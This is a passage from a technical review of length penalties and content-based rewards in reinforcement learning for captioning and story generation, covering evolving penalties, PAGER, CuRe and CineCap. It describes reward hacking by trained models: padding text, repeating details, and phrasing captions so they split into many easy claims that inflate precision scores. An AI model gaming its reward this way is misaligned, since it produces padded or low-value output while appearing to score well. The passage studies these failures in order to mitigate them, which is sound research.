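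The delay that Yuan and colleagues recommend should carry over more easily. A captioner that has not yet learned the output format also fails in ways unrelated to length, and an early length reward could respond wrongly to those failures. A rising target makes sense partly because the length scores cancel when every caption in a group has reached a constant minimum, and a higher minimum makes them differ again. Longer captions are then better only if the current ones still lack content that readers want, and the losses in *ToolRL* show the risk of assuming that they do.

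A controller based on average length should work on captions if the videos in each batch need similar amounts of text. In a mixed batch, captions of 500 and 4,500 tokens can average 2,500, and the controller would leave the weight unchanged even if the short captions were incomplete and the long ones padded. Using the average ratio of caption length to reference length would account for differences between videos, but captions that are too short could still offset ones that are too long.

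### Penalties found during training

A schedule can also respond to the kind of padding that appears. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short stories and clinical counselling replies. The penalties change over time, but at any given time the same ones apply to every prompt.

For the stories, they trained a model from the Qwen3.5 family for 200 steps with a reward model based on people's preferences between stories. The reward for each story is

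reward model's score − 0.5 · number of penalties that the story triggers

The list of penalties starts empty and changes as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores and labels showing which ones beat their group's average.
2. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring rollouts, since training reinforces those, and writes each flaw as a rule that a judge could apply to a single rollout. A rule needs examples from at least two prompts.
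3. A second check rejects rules that overlap with active penalties. Each round adds at most one new penalty.
4. A smaller judge model checks every new rollout against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts in a step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues don't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty of 0.5 keeps its size relative to the reward model's score.

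The process added penalties for excessive length at steps 25, 30 and 45. The step 25 rule penalizes stories of well over 2,000 words with scene jumps or extra epilogues that dilute the plot. The step 30 rule penalizes stories of similar length that repeat the same kind of confrontation. The step 45 rule revises the step 25 rule, which must have left the list in the meantime, and penalizes stories of more than 2,500 words that continue past a natural ending. Later penalties targeted sentimental epilogues (step 50) and chains of revelations that add words without advancing the plot (step 180).

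Unlike a fixed ceiling, these rules combine a word count with a description of the padding, so they might not penalize a long story that has a good reason for its length. They are also less exact, because the judge has to estimate word counts that a program could calculate. The rule from step 25 contrasts the story with lower-scoring ones in its group, but the judge doesn't receive those stories.

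Story quality improved with the penalties, as measured by the benchmark EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100. The last column shows the reward model's average score late in training.

| Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the quality of the stories fell. The final stories scored 5.7 points higher on the benchmark with penalties. The length penalties may account for only part of this gain, because the run produced 15 penalties in total and the researchers did not test the length penalties separately. Without penalties, the stories also developed problems other than length, such as almost all containing the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.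 The researchers don't report average story lengths, so it is unclear how much shorter the stories became.

Another reason for caution is that GLM 5.2, the model that proposed the penalties, also scored the stories on the benchmark. In the counselling experiment, two other judge models confirmed the advantage of training with penalties, but the paper reports no such check for stories.

Baldo and colleagues also used the counselling experiment to test whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They added about 15,000 preference pairs to the original 30,000, each favouring a reply without the discovered flaws over one that had them, and then trained the counselling model again with the new reward model. Without penalties, the quality of its replies still declined late in training. With penalties, the flaws discovered were mostly different from the earlier ones. Several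 of the new penalties again concerned padding, but one was for replies that ended a conversation with only a word or two, such as "Night", which a penalty on length alone would have encouraged.

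## Length budgets based on content: PAGER, CuRe and CineCap

A penalty for padding must still allow the length that the content requires. One approach is to count the separate facts in a reference caption and allow more length for more facts, so that the budget depends on the reference's content rather than its wordiness. PAGER, a method for image captions, converts the count into an allowance of characters. CuRe and CineCap, both for video, compare the number of statements in the generated caption with the number in the reference.

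### An allowance of characters for each fact

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* introduced PAGER and used it to train Qwen3-VL-4B. Before training, a language model splits each detailed reference caption into a checklist of single visual facts, such as "The dog has white and black coloring". With n items on the checklist, the budget in characters is

B = 512 + 100 · n

and a caption of L characters receives a length term of

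−0.05 · log(1 + max(0, L − B))

An image with 20 items has a budget of 2,512 characters. With the natural logarithm, a caption of twice that length loses 0.39. The penalty rises very unevenly:

| Caption length | Characters over budget | Length term |
|---|---|---|
| 2,512 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,522 | 10 | −0.12 |
| 2,612 | 100 | −0.23 |
| 3,512 | 1,000 | −0.35 |
| 5,024 | 2,512 | −0.39 |
| 10,048 | 7,536 | −0.45 |

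The first 100 characters over the budget lower the reward by 0.23, and the next 2,412 lower it by only 0.16. One more correct detail on a 20-item checklist typically adds less than 0.1 to the rest of the reward. If a caption has just reached its budget, adding a detail that takes 100 characters therefore lowers its total reward. If the caption is already 1,000 characters over, the penalty for the same 100 characters is about 0.005, so adding the detail raises the total. The penalty therefore does little to stop captions far over the budget from growing.

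The budget is also fairly generous. After training, captions averaged just over 410 tokens on two test sets. At roughly four characters per token, a caption of that length fits the budget for any image with about a dozen or more checklist items.

The argument for varying the budget with content is based on a note about early development. When the researchers rewarded only coverage, the model repeated or reworded the details that carried the most weight. A length penalty helped, but a fixed budget could then cut too much from captions for images with a lot to describe. The researchers give no numbers for this comparison, so we don't know how much better the variable budget works.

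### Where long captions go wrong

PAGER's other rewards depend on where in a caption the mistakes occur. To locate them, PAGER tested six captioning models on 198 images. A judge model compared each caption with the checklist and marked every item as supported, contradicted or missing. It also quoted the passage that supported or contradicted an item, so the researchers could assign the item to a sentence.

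A sentence counts as supported if it supports at least one item, and as contradicted if it only contradicts items. If it matches no item, it counts as generic. A missing fact has no position in the caption, so this method cannot locate omissions. It can only show where the caption's sentences state none of the reference's facts. The table averages the results over the six models and weights each sentence by the importance of the facts it concerns.

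| Part of the caption | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Contradictions peak in the middle, where captions move from the main objects to finer details. In the last quarter, contradictions fall almost to their initial level, while generic text nearly triples. A typical generic sentence describes the overall atmosphere as calm and pleasant. Contradictions still outweigh generic text at the end.

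The detailed human captions showed neither pattern, with at least 93% of the text supported in every quarter. However, the researchers derived each checklist from the same caption they were testing, so a near-perfect score was expected. In a more useful check, two volunteers compared 150 of the models' contradicted sentences with the images. They found that 139 were wrong, three were correct but conflicted with the reference, and eight were unclear.

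### Separate rewards for the middle and the end

PAGER's total reward adds three terms to the length term:

- Coverage is the weight of the supported items minus half the weight of the contradicted ones, divided by the total weight. Missing items count as zero, so the model has no need to guess.
- The middle reward gives 30% extra credit for supported details of appearance or interaction in the second and third quarters.
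- The ending penalty is 0.2 times the share of generic sentences in the last quarter. If one of four closing sentences is generic, the caption loses 0.05.

The researchers then removed these terms one at a time. They also tried replacing the middle and ending terms with a single reward that gives more weight to later text. This table counts every sentence equally, so its percentages differ from those above.

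| Training | Contradicted, middle | Supported, last quarter | Contradicted, last quarter | Generic, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Full PAGER | 35.4% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| No middle reward | 41.5% | 41.8% | 24.1% | 34.1% |
| No ending penalty | 36.1% | 37.4% | 24.8% | 37.8% |
| No length term | 36.7% | 40.8% | 25.2% | 34.0% |
| More weight for later text | 35.9% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 30.7% |

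Without the middle reward, nearly all the improvement in the middle disappears. Giving more weight to later text makes endings less generic but more often false, which supports treating the two problems separately. Removing the length term worsens every column by one to three percentage points. The researchers don't report caption lengths for these versions, so it is unclear whether captions grew without the length term.

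The reference neither supports nor contradicts a false detail about something it never mentions. The ending penalty does not catch such details either, because its judge checks only whether a sentence is concrete. They therefore go unpenalized until the caption exceeds its budget, but they seem to have remained rare. Volunteers examined about 100 unmatched closing sentences each from the model before and after training, and found 4% visually wrong before and 5% after.

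Training made the model's captions longer but may not have added many facts. On the IIW-400 test set, average length rose from 257 to 412 tokens, while the number of facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.46 to 3.43. Multiplying these averages gives about 14 facts per caption both before and after training. On a second test set, DOCCI, the same calculation gives an increase from about 12 facts to 14, with captions 85% longer. An allowance of 100 characters per fact leaves plenty of room for wordiness, since the example about the dog's colouring takes only 36.

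Readers nevertheless preferred PAGER's captions. Five volunteers ranked captions of 100 images from three models: PAGER, a CapRL model of the same size, and a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning. PAGER received 77.8% of the first-place votes and CapRL 18.2%. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers but did not know which model had written each caption. CapRL scored higher on DCScore, at 0.552 against PAGER's 0.526 on IIW-400, with captions that averaged 475 tokens.

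In a published example, PAGER's description of an arcade machine ends with a summary of textures and colours that largely repeats earlier details, followed by an assurance that the caption contains no speculation. The rewards miss this repetition because the details are concrete and so would not count as generic.

### Counting claims instead of characters

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) use claim counts directly in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CuRe, splits the model's caption into individual claims and sorts them into ten categories, such as actions, objects and lighting. A large vision model checks each claim against the video, then matches the supported claims one to one with claims from a reference caption written by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

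The length term depends on ρ, the number of claims in the caption divided by the number in the reference. With the published settings, the penalty is

0.2 · min(1, max(0, ρ − 1.5))

If the reference has 40 claims, a caption can make up to 60 without penalty. It loses 0.1 for 80 claims and 0.2 for 100 or more. Unlike the range of token lengths set by Ye and colleagues, this rule counts only claims, so a rambling caption with few claims is not penalized.

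Most of the pressure against surplus detail comes from another part of the reward. A supported claim earns full credit if it matches the reference and half credit if it doesn't. Let C be the number of claims in the caption, S the number that the video supports, M the number that also match the reference, and R the number in the reference. Within each category,

precision = (M + 0.5 · (S − M)) / C

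coverage = (M + 0.5 · E) / (R + 0.5 · E)

where E is the number of supported but unmatched claims, capped at R − M. Gao and colleagues added the cap because, without it, the captioner could raise its coverage score with correct but redundant details. After averaging over the categories, the total reward is 0.7 times precision plus 0.3 times coverage, minus the penalty.

The following hypothetical example has one category and a reference with 40 claims. The second caption is the first plus 40 true details that aren't in the reference.

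| Claims | Supported | Matched | Precision | Coverage | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 28 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 76 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Even without the count penalty, the total would fall to 0.68. An extra claim that earns half credit moves precision toward 0.5, so it raises precision only when it is below 0.5. The count penalty therefore matters most for a weak captioner, which could otherwise raise its precision by adding safe but unimportant details.

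### Results for CuRe

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on about 78,000 captions from Gemini 3.0 Pro, then ran GRPO on 8,000 videos with eight rollouts each. The table compares rewards on two benchmarks. On VCapsBench, a text-only model uses each video's caption to answer questions about the video.

| Reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K coverage | DREAM-1K F1 | VCapsBench accuracy |
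|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 64.5 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 65.2 |
| Basic claim precision and coverage | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 65.1 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 66.0 |
| CuRe coverage only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 65.7 |
| Full CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 | 67.8 |

The model trained with the full reward had the highest F1 score and question-answering accuracy. Its coverage of the DREAM-1K events was 2.5 points lower than the fine-tuned model's, but its precision was 16.8 points higher, so the F1 gain came entirely from fewer unsupported events.

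The count penalty appears only in the full reward, so no version tests it separately. Its effect could be large. The full reward gives precision a weight of 0.7, yet it raised DREAM-1K precision by five points more than a reward based on precision alone. Limiting the number of claims might explain this, since making fewer claims tends to raise precision. The difference could also be due to chance, because every result comes from a single training run. Gao and colleagues report no caption lengths or claim counts that could help settle this.

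In a separate test, a text-only model answered questions from six video benchmarks using only the captions. Its average accuracy was 53.7% with captions from CuRe and 48.1% with captions from the original model. For the longest videos in VideoMME, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 56.3%. These gains include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, but they show that captions can make fewer unsupported claims without becoming less useful.

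### Statement counts against a length term

*CineCap* (Mao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares a length term with a term based on statement counts. Its model describes how a video was filmed, including camera movement, framing and depth of field. A judge counts the statements in the caption, the statements in the reference and the matches between them. Completeness is the number of matches divided by the number of statements in the reference, and accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of statements in the caption. The main reward gives completeness and accuracy a weight of 0.5 each.

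With only these two rewards, accuracy tended to dominate, and the model favoured shorter, more cautious captions. Mao and colleagues therefore added a coverage term with a weight of 0.1:

−min(1, |reference statements − caption statements| / reference statements)

Unlike CuRe's penalty, it discourages captions with too few statements as well as too many. In the final version, it applies only when accuracy exceeds 0.75, a condition the researchers call a gate.

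| Reward | Completeness | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 69.36 | 71.08 | 70.21 |
| Completeness and accuracy | 71.40 | 74.52 | 72.93 |
| With a length term | 73.29 | 70.20 | 71.71 |
| With the coverage term, no gate | 72.27 | 73.96 | 73.11 |
| With the gated coverage term | 72.38 | 74.80 | 73.57 |

Mao and colleagues call the length term a "length penalty" but give no formula for it. It probably favoured longer captions, perhaps by penalising those shorter than some target. Completeness rose by 1.9 points and accuracy fell by 4.3, whereas a penalty on long captions would normally have the opposite effects. They also take the result to show that longer captions are more complete but less accurate.

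The experiment is therefore evidence against encouraging length to improve completeness, but not against limiting it. Since the target and weight of the length term are unknown, a better-tuned version might have done less damage. The gated coverage term beat no length control by only 0.64 points on 472 videos, a difference small enough that repeating the training could change it. The reference captions average about 66 words, so the result may not carry over to descriptions of several hundred words.

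The gate can also lower the reward when a caption becomes more accurate, because the coverage term is never positive and applies only to captions that pass the accuracy threshold. Suppose the reference has 20 statements and a caption has 12, nine of which match. Its accuracy is exactly 0.75, so the coverage term stays off and the reward is 0.600. If the model removes one wrong statement, accuracy rises to 0.82, but the coverage term now subtracts 0.045 and the reward falls to 0.589. A bonus for reaching the right count, given only to accurate captions, would avoid this problem.

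### Longer video captions without better scores

Supervised training provides further evidence that longer captions are not necessarily better. In *Parallelized Autoregressive Decoding for Omni-Modal Dense Video Captioning*, Zeng, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find and describe each event in a video. Ordinary fine-tuning made the base model's captions 2.5 times as long without improving the caption metrics.

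The table shows results on the ChronusAV benchmark. Similarity measures how closely the captions match the references in meaning, and the location score measures how well the model finds the events. The token counts in the first three rows are calculated from the published decoding times.

| Model | Tokens per video | Similarity | Event location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 135 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
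| Ordinary fine-tuning | 340 | 17.6 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning with event planning | 540 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| Full method, PadCaptioner | 549 | 38.8 | 61.8 |
| ChronusOmni, the previous best | 685 | 36.8 | 60.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made captions about 200 tokens longer but left similarity unchanged. When the model learned to plan the events before describing them, captions grew by another 200 tokens and similarity more than doubled. PadCaptioner then scored slightly higher than ChronusOmni with captions 20% shorter.

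### Errors and costs of counting content

The number of claims depends on how finely a model splits the text. "A large brown dog runs" could be one claim or four. PAGER avoids part of this problem by splitting only the reference, once, before training, so the captioner cannot change its own budget. CuRe splits every new caption, so the captioner could learn phrasing that breaks into many easy claims.

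Suppose a caption has 15 correct claims and five false ones. Rephrasing the caption to split ten of the correct claims in two raises the share of correct claims from 75% to 83% without adding information. CuRe's matching rule counters this by allowing only one half of each split claim to match the reference. If all 15 correct claims originally matched, precision falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

CuRe uses Qwen3-VL-235B to split the model's captions into claims and Gemini 3.0 Pro to split the references. Both use the same prompt but may still divide text differently, which would skew the count ratio. If Qwen finds 50 claims where Gemini would find 40, a caption identical to the reference has a ratio of 1.25. The real tolerance is then 1.2 times the reference's content instead of 1.5.

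A model can also add true but unnecessary claims, much as the medical checklists encouraged longer answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and the number of supported facts, and the trained model won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original. Rewarding precision and relevance instead gave a win rate of 54.4%. With all three rewards and a high weight on the number of facts, answers contained 88% more facts than the original model's, but the win rate was 45.7%.

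*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same weakness in another reward based on the numbers of supported and total claims. That reward also had a relevance term, but the term had little influence. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes counting a passage towards precision only if it is correct and necessary. For captions, a judge would need to know what the reader wants in order to decide which details are necessary.

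Relying on references creates the opposite risk of penalising useful details. If a reference omits half the visible objects, PAGER's budget is too small and CuRe gives true claims about those objects only half credit. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes a baseline judge that is told the reference may be incomplete and that a correct detail should not lose credit merely because the reference lacks it. Giving such details full credit would score thorough captions more fairly, but it would also remove CuRe's main defence against trivial details.

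The judges also make mistakes. PAGER's training judge had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89 with human labels on 347 decisions, but it was least reliable at recognising contradictions. It compares text only with a reference text, so it inherits any errors in the reference. CuRe's judge takes the video as input, but it belongs to the same model family as the captioner and may miss the same things. Gao and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with people.

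This checking takes far more computation than counting tokens. PAGER's main run used 32 A100 processors for about two days, with an eight-billion-parameter judge. CuRe took about 2,000 processor-hours. Its training produced 64,000 captions, and a model with 235 billion parameters had to split each one into claims, then check and match them. Most of this computation goes to judging the content, so a designer who already uses claims to measure precision and coverage can add a count-based length term with almost no extra computation.
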